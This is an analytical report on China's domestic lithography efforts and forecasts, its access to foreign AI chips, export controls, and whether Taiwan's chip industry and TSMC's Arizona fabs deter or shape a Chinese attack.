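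In March 2026, however, a co-founder of SMIC and the heads of YMTC, the toolmaker Naura and a design-software company jointly called their own industry "small, fragmented, and weak".

In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai was making immersion DUV lithography machines. ASML lost about $44 billion in market value after the report. Reuters identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna, which has taken on engineers from SMEE, China's oldest maker of lithography machines, and from Yuliangsheng, a younger firm with ties to Huawei. It planned about five machines for 2026 and 20 for 2027, compared with the roughly 130 that ASML delivers each year.

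The first five machines were to go to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT for production-line testing. According to Slashdot's summary of the news, most of the parts are Chinese, but some critical ones still come from Japan, and delays at local suppliers have held back output. Japan could therefore slow the programme by restricting those parts. Nobody has shown the machine in public or published its speed or accuracy. SMIC has been testing a Yuliangsheng machine since September 2025, and the Financial Times compared its design to ASML's NXT:1950i, which is more than 15 years old.

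Twenty machines, rather than five, would add substantial capacity if they worked well. Suppose each handled 100 wafers an hour, less than a third of the speed of ASML's best, and ran 70 percent of the time. It would make about 613,000 exposures a year. At 34 exposures per wafer, 20 such machines could print the critical layers of about 30,000 wafers a month, several times what Huawei's plan for 2026 requires. Accuracy is a bigger worry than the number of machines. In multipatterning, the errors of successive exposures add up. ASML's best machines align layers to within 2.5 nm, and a Chinese machine with twice that error might produce 7 nm wafers with almost no working chips.

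### An EUV machine that has not printed a wafer

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. The team, which includes former ASML engineers, built it with parts from old ASML machines and the second-hand market. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and reassemble them to learn how they work. The prototype produces EUV light but has not exposed a wafer. The government wants working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

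China still has much work to do on EUV lithography. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts of EUV light, while ASML's production machines run at around 600. At the same exposure dose, a machine with a sixth of the light takes about six times as long to expose each wafer. Mirrors may be an even harder problem, because Zeiss makes the relevant optics only for ASML. China has also barely begun work on EUV photoresist, according to the AI Futures Project, so a Chinese EUV machine might depend on photoresist from Japan.

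### Does ASML's history predict China's?

In June 2026, a month before the news from Shanghai, the AI Futures Project published a forecast that uses ASML's history as a base rate. It estimates when Chinese immersion machines that can make 7 nm chips, and Chinese EUV machines that can make 5 nm chips, will be in large-scale commercial use. The AI Futures Project estimated each date in two ways. The first starts with the year China began and adds the time the world's chip industry took to get from its first efforts to the milestone. The second matches China's latest prototype to the most similar old ASML machine and adds the time ASML and its customers took to get from that machine to the milestone.

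| Milestone and method | Time it took ASML and its customers | Added to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUV, industry | 30 years, from the first DUV research tool (1988) to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018) | SMEE's founding, 2002 | 2032 |
| DUV, industry | 27 years, from ASML's first DUV machine (1991) to 2018 | SMEE's first similar machine, 2011 | 2038 |
| DUV, product | 8 years, from ASML's 2007 machines to one capable of 7 nm (2015) | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 2033 |
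| DUV, product | 11 years, from the 2007 machines to TSMC's 7 nm production | Same prototype, 2025 | 2036 |
| EUV, industry | 23 years, from an American research consortium (1997) to TSMC's 5 nm production (2020) | "Made in China 2025" plan, 2015 | 2038 |
| EUV, industry | Same 23 years | Serious Chinese effort, 2021 | 2044 |
| EUV, product | 12 years, from a 2008 demonstration machine to 2020 | Shenzhen prototype, 2025 | 2037 |
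| EUV, product | 14 years, from a 2006 demonstration machine to 2020 | Same prototype, 2025 | 2039 |

The forecast dates centre on about 2035 for DUV and run from the late 2030s into the 2040s for EUV. The forecasters present them as a starting point to adjust. China knows which approaches worked, so it can skip ASML's dead ends, such as a xenon light source. It can also steal designs, hire away staff and take apart imported DUV machines, and it will have much better AI for the engineering than ASML had. On the other hand, ASML developed its machines alongside TSMC, Samsung and Intel, and had suppliers such as Zeiss that were already the best in their fields.

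One company's history is a weak basis for a forecast. Part of the 27 years ASML took to reach a 7 nm machine, from 1991 to 2018, may also reflect the pace of the market more than the difficulty of the machine. ASML built what its customers wanted for each generation of chips, and nobody wanted 7 nm in 1995. SMIC also has a working 7 nm process already, so it can use a Chinese machine for a single layer and compare the result with ASML's. TSMC could not do this when it was inventing the process.

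The forecasters already expected Yuliangsheng to have a machine similar to the NXT:1950i around 2027, so the July news does not refute their forecast. By their account, ASML first shipped that model in 2009, six years before its 7 nm-capable machine and nine years before TSMC's 7 nm production. Adding those intervals to 2026, the year of the Chinese machines, gives 2032 to 2035, almost the same range as before. The term "mass production" overstated the progress, since it referred to five machines that still had to pass tests. Such claims also call for caution in general because, according to CSIS, Chinese officials and companies win money and recognition by announcing breakthroughs. The forecast would be in serious doubt if SMIC made 7 nm chips in volume on Chinese machines before 2030. A first sign of that would be production wafers with a published yield.

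Analysts at the bank UBS were more optimistic about China's DUV machines in September 2026. They expected high-volume manufacturing of immersion machines within two to five years, but no viable EUV machine within a decade. They judged from patents on lasers and light sources that China was about where ASML was in 2004, 15 years before ASML mass-produced EUV machines. Patents are an indirect measure, since a company can patent a light source long before it can keep one running in a fab.

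| Forecast | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, June 2026 | 7 nm-capable machines in large-scale use, 2032–2038 | 5 nm-capable machines in large-scale use, 2037–2044 |
| UBS, September 2026 | High-volume manufacturing, 2028–2031 | Not within a decade |
| Patel, March 2026 | Fully Chinese machines by 2030, perhaps 100 a year | Working machines by 2030, but not many |

Patel called his figure of 100 machines a shot in the dark. The DUV forecasts disagree less than their dates suggest, because a Chinese company could make dozens of immersion machines a year by 2030 for 28 nm chips and still need several more years to make them accurate enough for 7 nm. All three put volume production of EUV after 2030. Ahn Jin-ho, a materials scientist at Hanyang University in South Korea, also thinks it unlikely within a decade, according to The Star's *China's EUV goals not likely this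 decade* (2026).

### Getting computing power without fabs

China can also obtain compute from chips made in foreign fabs, most simply by buying them. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers if the American government took 25 percent of the revenue. An H200 does as much arithmetic as an H100, so a million of them would add more compute than all the Ascend chips in Huawei's plan for 2026. Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal began an inquiry into these payments in November 2026 (Senate Finance Committee's *Wyden and Neal Begin to Investigate Administration Scheme* (2026)). Beijing has its own reasons to limit purchases of Nvidia chips, and in 2025 it told Chinese technology companies to stop buying some that Washington still allowed.

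Smuggling adds an unknown amount to China's computing power. Nvidia had long maintained that nobody was diverting its most advanced chips to China, but on 3 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that he believed smuggling was taking place (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He said that one systems maker had employees working to divert computers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia CEO Tells Senators Computers With Its Chips Are Being Smuggled* (2026). The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

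Chinese companies can also rent chips in foreign data centres. Export rules mainly govern where a chip goes, so a company in Beijing may be able to use processors in Malaysia that it could not import. Estimates of the stock inside China leave out this rented computing power, so the country's real access is above the 10 percent that Epoch AI's figures suggest. Rented computing power is also the easiest kind to lose, because the data centre's owner can close the account.

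Chinese purchases, smuggling and rental of foreign chips all grow with world production. If 4 percent of the world's new chips reached Chinese users in these ways, they would match what Huawei and Cambricon together plan to make in 2026, and the amount would grow 2.5-fold a year without any effort by Chinese fabs. For the next few years, enforcement of the rules on chips may matter as much as anything SMIC does. But China would still depend on the foreign fabs it is trying to do without.

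Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, reduces the compute needed to develop a model but doesn't add to the supply. A Chinese developer can use it to copy abilities that took an American developer a great deal of experimentation. Patel expects this to get harder as American companies sell finished work and hide their models' reasoning. A distilled model also needs as many chips to serve its users as any other model of its size.

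### Do the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

ASML has repeatedly argued that a blockade would speed up China's development of its own tools, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). Dutch members of parliament similarly warned the US Congress in December 2026 that the MATCH Act could undermine the technological lead it is meant to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026). ASML has an obvious interest in this argument because it gets about a fifth of its sales from China, but the argument could still be right.

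The House Select Committee on the CCP replies that China was already trying as hard as it could. A Chinese roadmap from 2015, long before the broad controls, called for domestic immersion machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. The state's main chip fund has raised about $100 billion in three rounds. The committee doubts that Chinese toolmakers could usefully spend much more.

Chinese toolmakers lacked customers as well as money and ambition. SMEE built a 90 nm machine in 2011 but sold almost none, because fabs that could buy from ASML had no reason to risk their yield on it. In 2023 a Chinese semiconductor executive told the Financial Times that no chipmaker had dared to run such a machine in its fab. Toolmakers improve their products by watching them fail on real wafers, so they needed fabs to use their machines. Export controls gave fabs a reason to do so, which subsidies had not. Domestic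 equipment rose from 10 to 35 percent of purchases in the three years after the controls of October 2022. Beijing's purchasing rules also contributed, and nobody can say how much of the rise would have happened without the controls.

Continued sales also help Chinese toolmakers, since engineers can take imported machines apart. More importantly, the machines let China make chips now. A ban on immersion machines and their servicing would reduce China's chip output in the late 2020s, but China might then have its own machines earlier in the 2030s. Whether a ban would benefit the United States overall depends on when computing power matters most. TNW points out that if UBS is right, the Dutch licences will become much less effective within two to five years, so a government that wants to use them has little time.

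### Why slow AI progress would favour China

In a March 2026 interview with Dylan Patel, Dwarkesh Patel suggested that the United States wins if AI advances quickly and China wins if progress is slow. Dylan Patel agreed, though he doubted that America's advantage required AGI. OpenAI and Anthropic were each heading for about 10 gigawatts of computing power by the end of 2027, and no Chinese developer was growing nearly as fast. If that investment pays off, AI revenue will pay for more chips. If the returns disappoint, American companies may cut back while China keeps building its own complete supply chain.

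Simple arithmetic supports him. If Chinese output is a share r of American designers' output, and the two grow by yearly factors a and b, they draw level after

ln(1/r)/ln(a/b) years

If r is 4 percent and Chinese output triples every year while American designers keep up 2.5-fold growth, China would take almost 18 years to match American annual output. If a shortage of EUV machines or money slows American growth to 1.5-fold, it would take less than five years. Matching the installed stock would take longer. But tripling every year means growing 81-fold in four years. SMIC could cover part of that by moving wafers from phone chips to AI chips. CXMT would have to raise its HBM output almost as steeply, and under the MATCH Act it would have to do so without new immersion machines from ASML or service for its existing ones.

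## Does Taiwan's chip industry protect the island from attack?

China's lack of good lithography machines helps the United States only while TSMC keeps producing. Most of TSMC's fabs are in Taiwan, which is about 130 km from the Chinese coast at its nearest point. Some people believe the fabs keep the island safe. Craig Addison, a journalist who covered Asia's electronics industry, proposed this idea in a 2000 newspaper article and then in a book, *Silicon Shield* (2001). Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, popularized the term "silicon shield" in a 2021 article in *Foreign Affairs*.

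A 2024 article in Domino Theory, an online magazine about Taiwan, separates two mechanisms within the idea that chips protect Taiwan. China could hold back because a war would cut off chips it needs, or because the United States and other countries need the chips and might fight to protect them.

### What would make the shield work?

The first mechanism works only if China cannot replace Taiwan's chips in time and its leaders care enough about the loss for it to affect their decision. They must also expect to keep getting the chips if they stay at peace, because the threat of losing the supply does not deter a country that expects to lose it anyway. The second mechanism works only if dependence on the chips would push an American president towards fighting China rather than making a deal with it, and Chinese leaders believe this.

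A simple model shows how the two fit together. Let G be what China's leaders think they would gain by taking Taiwan while the United States stayed out, H what they would lose if it fought, and p the probability they give to its fighting. An attack looks worthwhile to them if (1 − p)G is greater than pH. Suppose a war would also cost China chips worth L, whether or not the United States joined in. The condition for attacking then becomes

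p < (G − L)/(G + H)

Taiwan's chip industry could deter China in two ways. An attack could cut off chips that China needs, and America's own dependence on Taiwan's chips could make Beijing expect it to intervene. Suppose China would gain 2 units from an attack if America stayed out and lose 1 if America intervened. China would then attack whenever it put the chance of intervention below 67 percent. If it would also lose 0.2 units from the disruption to its chip supply in either case, that threshold would fall to 60 percent. Leaders who put the chance at 62 percent would now hold back, but leaders who put it at 40 percent would attack even if American dependence on chips raised their estimate to 50 percent.

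Nobody can measure the quantities in the model, but it shows that losing Taiwan's chips could seriously hurt China and still not deter it from attacking. The expected loss would change China's decision only if its reasons for and against attacking were otherwise nearly balanced.

### How much would China lose?

China got about 36 percent of its imported chips from Taiwan, according to Domino Theory. China imported roughly $385 billion worth of chips in 2024, so Taiwan's share would be close to $140 billion. Chinese factories put many of these chips into phones, computers and appliances for export.

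Losing Taiwan's fabs would have hurt China more in Addison's day. Jason Hsu, a former Taiwanese legislator now at the Hudson Institute, told Domino Theory that around 2000 China needed Taiwanese help to build its technology sector and TSMC was eager to expand there. American export controls have since denied China the best AI chips, and China's share of TSMC's revenue fell from about 20 percent in 2019 to 11 percent in 2024. If Taiwan's fabs stopped producing now, China would lose few AI chips, while the United States would lose most of its supply.

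The export controls cover only a small part of the chip trade, and a sudden loss of ordinary chips would still close Chinese factories today, which gives China a reason not to attack. That reason weakens as Chinese fabs expand, because they can make ordinary chips with tools they already own. Much of the remaining economic damage would come from sanctions and interrupted shipping, which would hurt China even if Taiwan made no chips.

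Beijing's aims may also outweigh any economic loss. Under China's Anti-Secession Law of 2005, the state would use force if Taiwan secedes, if a major event occurs that would lead to secession, or if the possibilities for peaceful unification are exhausted. None of these conditions concerns trade. The law is a public warning and would be unlikely to list reasons for restraint, so it is weak evidence about private calculations. Still, it is consistent with the view of Chien-Huei Wu of Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research academy, who told Domino Theory that China would invade for national pride and not for TSMC. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2023 that semiconductors would neither cause an invasion nor prevent one.

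Some Chinese statements describe the fabs as something to capture. In a 2022 speech, Chen Wenling, chief economist at a state-backed think tank in Beijing, said that if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia, China must take Taiwan and seize TSMC. She complained that the company was already moving production to the United States. Her remarks show that dependence on Taiwan's chips can be seen as a reason to invade as well as a reason for restraint, though she does not speak for the leadership and it is doubtful that captured fabs would run.

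### Would the United States fight for chips?

The United States protected Taiwan long before it bought chips there. President Truman sent the Seventh Fleet into the Taiwan Strait in 1950, and a defence treaty followed in 1954. TSMC was founded in 1987 and was still small when President Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups in response to China firing missiles into the waters around Taiwan in 1995 and 1996. The Trump administration's National Security Strategy of December 2025 attributes the attention to Taiwan partly to its chips but mostly to its location, which controls access to the western Pacific. Wu similarly argues that a Chinese-held Taiwan would put China in direct confrontation with Japan, an American treaty ally, and would damage American credibility in the region.

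Chips could still affect whether the United States defends Taiwan. The defence treaty ended in 1980, and the Taiwan Relations Act, which has governed relations since, provides for arms sales but does not oblige the United States to fight. A president would therefore need reasons to intervene, and the economic reason has grown. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI, brought in 68 percent of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to TSMC's October 2026 earnings call.

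It is less clear that a country would fight for a supply that the fighting would stop. People who believe the United States would fight for Taiwan's chips often compare them to Kuwait's oil. In 1991 an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells as they left, yet Kuwait's output recovered within about two years. Fabs are much easier to disable than oil fields and take longer to rebuild. The United States would probably lose the chips in the first days of a war whether or not it joined.

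The United States could still fight to keep China from taking the fabs or to restart them later. But a president who mainly wanted to avoid a short-term loss of chips might prefer a settlement. China could encourage this by choosing a partial blockade instead of an invasion. If its coast guard inspected ships but let chip exports through, American companies that depend on Taiwan's chips would keep getting them and would have reason to argue against a military response.

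American politicians sometimes complain about their country's dependence on Taiwanese chips. In a 2024 interview with Bloomberg Businessweek, Trump said that Taiwan had taken America's chip business and should pay for its own defence.

Domino Theory gives one piece of evidence on the other side. After TSMC and the American government began discussing an Arizona fab in 2017, the government notified Congress of at least 41 arms sales to Taiwan in about seven years, compared with 27 in the decade before, so the yearly rate more than doubled. But Chinese military pressure on Taiwan also grew in those years, and American policy towards China hardened generally, so the increase cannot be attributed to chips.

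### What do war games and studies of trade add?

War games show why it matters whether the United States would defend Taiwan. In 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies published the results of 24 runs of a simulated Chinese invasion. China failed to conquer the island in most of them, though all sides took heavy losses. In the one run where Taiwan fought alone, China won. If Chinese planners reach similar conclusions, anything that makes American intervention more likely is valuable to Taiwan. The games can't be used to test whether chips make it more likely, because the designers decided in advance whether the United States would fight.

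Surveys also provide little evidence on whether chips protect Taiwan. In a 2022 poll by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, 40 percent of Americans favoured sending troops if China invaded, and 62 percent favoured using the navy to prevent a blockade, but the questions did not mention chips. Taiwan's own public is split on whether TSMC's expansion abroad makes the island less safe, according to Domino Theory, but Taiwanese opinion is poor evidence of what deters Beijing.

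Political scientists have tested the more general claim that trade prevents war, with conflicting results. John Oneal and Bruce Russett found that, from 1950 to 1985, pairs of countries that depended more on trade with each other had fewer military disputes. Katherine Barbieri studied 1870 to 1938 and found that heavy dependence made disputes more likely. The studies also measured dependence differently. Neither sample contains many cases like Taiwan, where one side denies that the other is a country.

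Dale Copeland's theory of trade expectations could reconcile such findings. He argues that dependence restrains a state while it expects trade to continue, but can push it towards war if it expects to be cut off. Japan got about 80 percent of its oil from the United States until the American embargo of 1941. Its leaders responded by attacking Pearl Harbor and seizing the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies.

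China's position is less desperate than Japan's was. It has its own fabs, and a shortage of AI chips does not threaten to immobilise its armed forces the way a lack of oil threatened Japan's. But Copeland's argument is relevant to the first mechanism, because export controls have changed China's expectations as well as its supply. Beijing can no longer assume that good behaviour will get it TSMC's best chips.

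This evidence suggests that the first mechanism is weak and getting weaker. The second is more plausible, but nobody has separated the effect of chips from America's older reasons for protecting Taiwan. This is hard to do because successful deterrence leaves no event to study and there is no similar case to compare with Taiwan.

### Lutnick's 50-50 demand and the January 2026 deal

The American government is trying to reduce its dependence on Taiwanese chips. In September 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the television channel NewsNation that he had proposed a 50-50 split, with the United States making half of the chips it needs and Taiwan the other half. He suggested that the dependence behind the silicon shield could make Taiwan harder to defend, asking how the United States would get the chips it needed to defend the island if Taiwan made 95 percent of them. Cheng Li-chiun,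 Taiwan's vice premier, replied within days that her negotiators had not discussed such a split and would not agree to one.

The two sides reached a trade deal in January 2026 that contains no such quota. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026), Taiwanese companies are to invest $250 billion directly in the United States, and Taiwan's government is to provide another $250 billion in credit guarantees to bring over other parts of the chip supply chain. The guarantees help companies borrow, so they are not a further $250 billion of promised spending.

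In return, the United States cut its general tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20 to 15 percent and offered chipmakers relief from tariffs on semiconductors. A Taiwanese company building a fab in the United States may import up to 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity without paying these tariffs. Once the fab is finished, the allowance falls to 1.5 times its capacity.

These allowances create a milder version of Lutnick's split. A company that makes one unit in the United States and imports 1.5 units tariff-free makes 40 percent of that supply (1 of 2.5 units) domestically. It can import more if it pays the tariff, so the 40 percent share is encouraged but not required. Lutnick also wanted to move 40 percent of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States, which Cheng called impossible.

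### TSMC's commitment: $265 billion or $365 billion?

TSMC's planned spending in Arizona was $12 billion in 2020, according to the company's page on the project. It rose to about $40 billion in 2022, $65 billion in 2024 and $165 billion in March 2025. In July 2026 the company added another $100 billion, for a total of $265 billion.

On 4 December 2026 TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, broke ground on the fifth Arizona fab beside President Trump and spoke of investing an additional $100 billion. Trump said this brought the total to $365 billion, and some news reports also counted it as new money. TSMC corrected them the same day. According to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026), the company said Wei meant the $100 billion announced in July and the total remains $265 billion. A White House official still repeated the higher figure. TSMC's figure is the one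 to use, since the company is spending the money and the July announcement is on record.

TSMC's $265 billion Arizona commitment will take many years to spend. The company's worldwide capital budget for 2026 is $60 billion to $64 billion, and at that rate the commitment equals more than four years of its total investment. When analysts asked Wei for a timeline in July, he said in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the company had a plan but no firm schedule, because the pace would depend on the market and on customers.

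### The Arizona timetable

TSMC is building six fabs and two packaging plants under its earlier plans, plus a research centre. The July announcement adds "four or more" fabs, in Wei's words, a count that includes packaging plants. The Department of Commerce puts the eventual total at 12 facilities. As of December 2026 they stand as follows:

| Facility | Process | Progress | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
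| Fab 1 | 4 nm | Running | Since late 2024 |
| Fab 2 | 3 nm | Built, installing tools | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Fab 3 | 2 nm and A16 | Under construction since April 2025, first tools due September 2027 | Probably 2028 or 2029 |
| Fab 4 | 2 nm and A16 | Early construction since spring 2026 | Around 2030 |
| Fab 5 | Newer than fab 4's | Ground broken December 2026 | No date |
| Fab 6 | Newer than fab 4's | Planned | No date |
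| Two packaging plants | Advanced packaging | First in early construction since spring 2026 | Reportedly from 2028 |
| Four or more further plants | 2 nm and newer, and packaging | Announced July 2026 | No date |

A16 is a version of the 2 nm process that supplies power through the back of the chip. TSMC also intends to make A14, its next full generation, on the Phoenix campus, but it is unclear how many of the fabs will use it (Deutscher, 2026, *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure*). The September 2027 date for fab 3's tools comes from Chen (2026), *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*. Fab 2 needs roughly a year between receiving its tools and volume production, and the estimate for fab 3 assumes a similar interval with some room for delay.

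Such dates have moved in both directions. In December 2022, TSMC (2022) expected fab 2 to start 3 nm production in 2026. The company later postponed this to 2028, then brought it forward to the second half of 2027 because American customers pressed for more chips, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). Liu blamed the slow early construction on American workers' reluctance to take long shifts, though TSMC is not a neutral source on its own delays.

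Fab 1 shows that the output can be substantial. At the December ceremony, Apple's Tim Cook said the fab would have made more than 100 million Apple chips by the end of the year, and AMD's Lisa Su said her company had shipped millions of processors from it. The fab can also make Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but not the newer 3 nm Rubin chips.

Arizona's AI chip production still depends on packaging in Taiwan. Nvidia celebrated the first Blackwell wafer from Arizona in October 2025, but the dies had to go to Taiwan to be joined with memory. TSMC's own American packaging plants and one that Amkor is building nearby should end this dependence from about 2028. Until then, a war that closed Taiwan's packaging lines would also halt production of most AI chips that start in Arizona. Packaging capacity has also become scarce again. Wei said in July that TSMC's shortage was limiting his customers' growth,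 and that he welcomed Intel's competing method because it would meet some of the demand.

### How much stays in Taiwan?

About 30 percent of TSMC's capacity at 2 nm and beyond will be in Arizona when the company has finished all the fabs it has announced, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*. Most of the rest will be in Taiwan. Wei said on the October call that TSMC would build 13 fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six abroad, which would put about 70 percent of the new sites in Taiwan.

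Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, gave a higher figure in January 2026. He expected Taiwan to hold 85 percent of capacity at 5 nm and better in 2030, with the United States at 15 percent, and Taiwan's share to fall to 80 percent in 2036. The two figures are compatible because his estimate covers older processes, which TSMC runs almost entirely in Taiwan, and because he gave it before the July increase.

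TSMC also introduces each process in Taiwan first. It began 2 nm production there in the fourth quarter of 2025 and expects to more than double that capacity in 2027. Two more 3 nm fabs are due to open in Tainan, one in the first half of 2027 and one a year later. Arizona will begin 3 nm production nearly five years after Taiwan did, and TSMC's second fab in Japan should begin in 2028. The company is also considering a site in Texas. Its German fab will make older types of chips for cars and industry.

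TSMC has a financial reason to keep most production in Taiwan. It expects its overseas fabs to reduce its gross margin by 3 to 4 percentage points over the next several years. The company can afford this with a margin around 66 percent, but it has little reason to move more production abroad than its customers and governments demand.

How far would Arizona go if Taiwan's fabs stopped? One gigawatt of Rubin chips takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, by Dylan Patel's estimate. Suppose fab 2 eventually makes 20,000 wafers a month, a plausible size for one fab, and uses them all for Rubin:

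20,000 × 12 ÷ 55,000 ≈ 4.4 GW a year

The world adds 20 to 30 GW a year, and fab 2 could supply 15 to 22 percent of that. This would require memory from South Korea and packaging outside Taiwan, and phone makers would have to go without the fab's chips. Kristy Hsu of the Chung-hua Institution for Economic Research said in 2024 that Arizona would meet less than 5 percent of American demand. The plans for Arizona have roughly quadrupled since then, but the United States would still lose most of its new AI chips if Taiwan's fabs stopped before 2030.

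### Taiwan's rules on exporting its newest processes

Taiwan's government also enforces this division. Its N−1 policy requires TSMC's overseas fabs to stay at least one generation behind the company's newest process in Taiwan. An amendment to the Statute for Industrial Innovation, passed in April 2025, lets the government refuse an overseas investment that would harm national security. Refusing approval is the government's main power, since the maximum fine is only NT$10 million, or about $310,000.

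In late 2025 Lin Fa-cheng, a deputy minister at Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council, described a stricter rule, N−2, which would keep overseas fabs two generations behind. Whether Arizona's timetable complies depends on what counts as a generation. When fab 2 starts making 3 nm chips in 2027, Taiwan will be making 2 nm chips, one generation ahead. If officials also count A16 as a generation, the gap will be two. The same question will arise when Arizona moves to 2 nm, since Taiwan plans to begin A14 production in 2028.

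Either rule would delay A14 in Arizona. A13 and A12, the successors TSMC plans for 2029, are extensions of A14, so the next full generation will probably not arrive before the 2030s. If Taiwan enforced even N−1 strictly, American fabs would have to wait until then to make A14. American officials want the newest chips made in the United States, and the rule is one of Taiwan's few formal ways to refuse.

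A separate law, Taiwan's National Security Act, protects the know-how. Since 2022, it has set a penalty of up to 12 years in prison for passing certain core technologies to China or other hostile forces. These technologies include chipmaking processes at 14 nm and below. TSMC may still take its processes to Phoenix with the government's approval.

### Does moving production abroad leave Taiwan less safe?

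One interpretation is that this construction removes America's reason to defend Taiwan. In 2023 Vivek Ramaswamy, then a candidate for the Republican presidential nomination, promised to defend Taiwan until the United States achieved semiconductor independence, which he expected by 2028, and suggested that the commitment would then lapse. Chinese officials have their own reasons to promote this interpretation, and they accuse Taiwan's government of giving TSMC away to the Americans.

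Ramaswamy's timetable was far too short, because by the end of 2028 Arizona will have only one 3 nm fab and perhaps its first 2 nm production. American dependence on Taiwan should last well beyond that, even if everything goes to plan. North American customers provide about three quarters of TSMC's revenue. If they bought a similar share of its newest chips, and Arizona made 30 percent of those chips and sold them all to North American customers, these customers would still get 60 percent of their supply from elsewhere.

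The other view is that the fabs bind the two economies together. Joseph Wu, a former Taiwanese foreign minister, said that countries wanting TSMC's investment should also think about Taiwan's situation. Kristy Hsu says most people in Taiwan credit this "chip diplomacy" for growing support from the United States, Japan and Europe. The Arizona fabs depend on research and experienced engineers in Taiwan. If Taiwan fell, the fabs could keep running for some time, but TSMC would struggle to develop and introduce new processes in Arizona. This dependence would give the United States a continuing interest in the island.

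Binding the two sides together does not give them equal power, however. TSMC can still slow construction of fabs it has not finished, and Wei's refusal to give a schedule keeps that option open. Once a fab is finished, TSMC cannot move it back to Taiwan. Washington could then threaten the company with tariffs or regulation, and Taiwan's government would have less to offer in return. Taiwan's bargaining power is greatest while the United States is still waiting for the fabs, so it has good reason to seek firm security commitments before they open.

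Whether relocation makes American intervention less likely also depends on what intervention could achieve. If the United States could save Taiwan's fabs by fighting, it would have less reason to fight once it had its own. But it seems more likely that a war would stop Taiwan's fabs whether or not the United States intervened, in which case domestic supply would mainly limit the economic damage. A president who knew that Arizona could keep producing some chips would be harder to intimidate with the threat of economic collapse. This is the sensible part of Lutnick's argument, and it suggests that some production outside Taiwan could make the island safer.

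Chips could also affect when China would choose to attack. Beijing has a reason to wait until the 2030s if it believes that America's interest in Taiwan comes mostly from chips and will fade as chip production in Arizona grows, but it has a reason to act earlier if it believes that having fabs at home will make the United States more willing to fight. Chinese leaders have not revealed which they believe, and the military balance in the Taiwan Strait probably matters more to them than chips.

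## Would an invader gain working chip factories?

Even if China conquered Taiwan and found TSMC's fabs undamaged, it could use them only if skilled engineers were willing to keep working and foreign supplies kept arriving, as Yadav and Reason point out in a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre. Assuming the fabs would be undamaged is also generous, because the fighting could wreck them or the defenders could do so on purpose.

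Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in the summer of 2022 that "nobody can control TSMC by force." Van Gerven reports in *TSMC chairman* that Liu said an invasion would leave the fabs "non-operable" because they cannot run without constant contact with suppliers abroad, who provide chemicals and replacement parts and help diagnose faults. Chen Ming-tong, then head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, said that China might get the golden hen, but the hen would not lay golden eggs.

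Both men wanted to discourage an attack, so they had reason to sound certain. But *After Israel and Ukraine* (Hunter, 2023) reports that Chris Miller, the historian who wrote *Chip War*, also thinks it would be extraordinarily difficult to keep the fabs running without imported goods and maintenance. Liu's claim partly depends on politics, because the fabs would lose their supplies only if foreign governments and companies cut them off.

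### What would run out first?

Assume for now that they did. Liu gave no timetable, and chipmakers rarely publish their stocks, so these estimates are rough:

| What the fabs need | Main suppliers now | After capture | When output would suffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM for AI chips | South Korean firms and Micron | Small stocks at packaging plants | Weeks |
| Service and parts for EUV machines | ASML | Service stops at once | Weeks to months |
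| Service and parts for other tools | American, Japanese and Dutch firms | Stocks, then some Chinese substitutes | Months |
| EUV photoresist | Japanese firms | Stocks, which spoil within about a year | Months |
| Other chemicals and gases | Many countries, including China | China could replace many of them | Months, or not at all |
| Masks | TSMC, using Japanese blanks | Existing masks stay usable | A year or more |
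| New chip designs | Mostly American firms | Chinese designers take over | A year or more |

Production of finished AI chips would probably stop first, because high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is so scarce that packaging plants are unlikely to hold much of it. Micron makes some of its memory in Taiwan, and China would capture those fabs too, but those fabs also need foreign parts and chemicals.

ASML's EUV machines would fail next. Yadav and Reason suggest that the machines might not work well for even a day without someone managing them, but they cite no evidence, and TSMC's own technicians would still be on the island. The machines seem more likely to last weeks or months, because the light source quickly dirties its mirror and wears out parts.

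ASML might be able to stop the machines sooner. Bloomberg Law's *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* (2024) cites anonymous sources who said that both companies could disable them. ASML had reassured Dutch officials that it could do so remotely, and the Netherlands had run simulations of an invasion. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment, according to the South China Morning Post's *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment if mainland China invades*. A remote shutdown would prevent an occupier from running the newest lines for weeks or months on existing stocks. The report concerned only EUV machines, so older lines might keep running.

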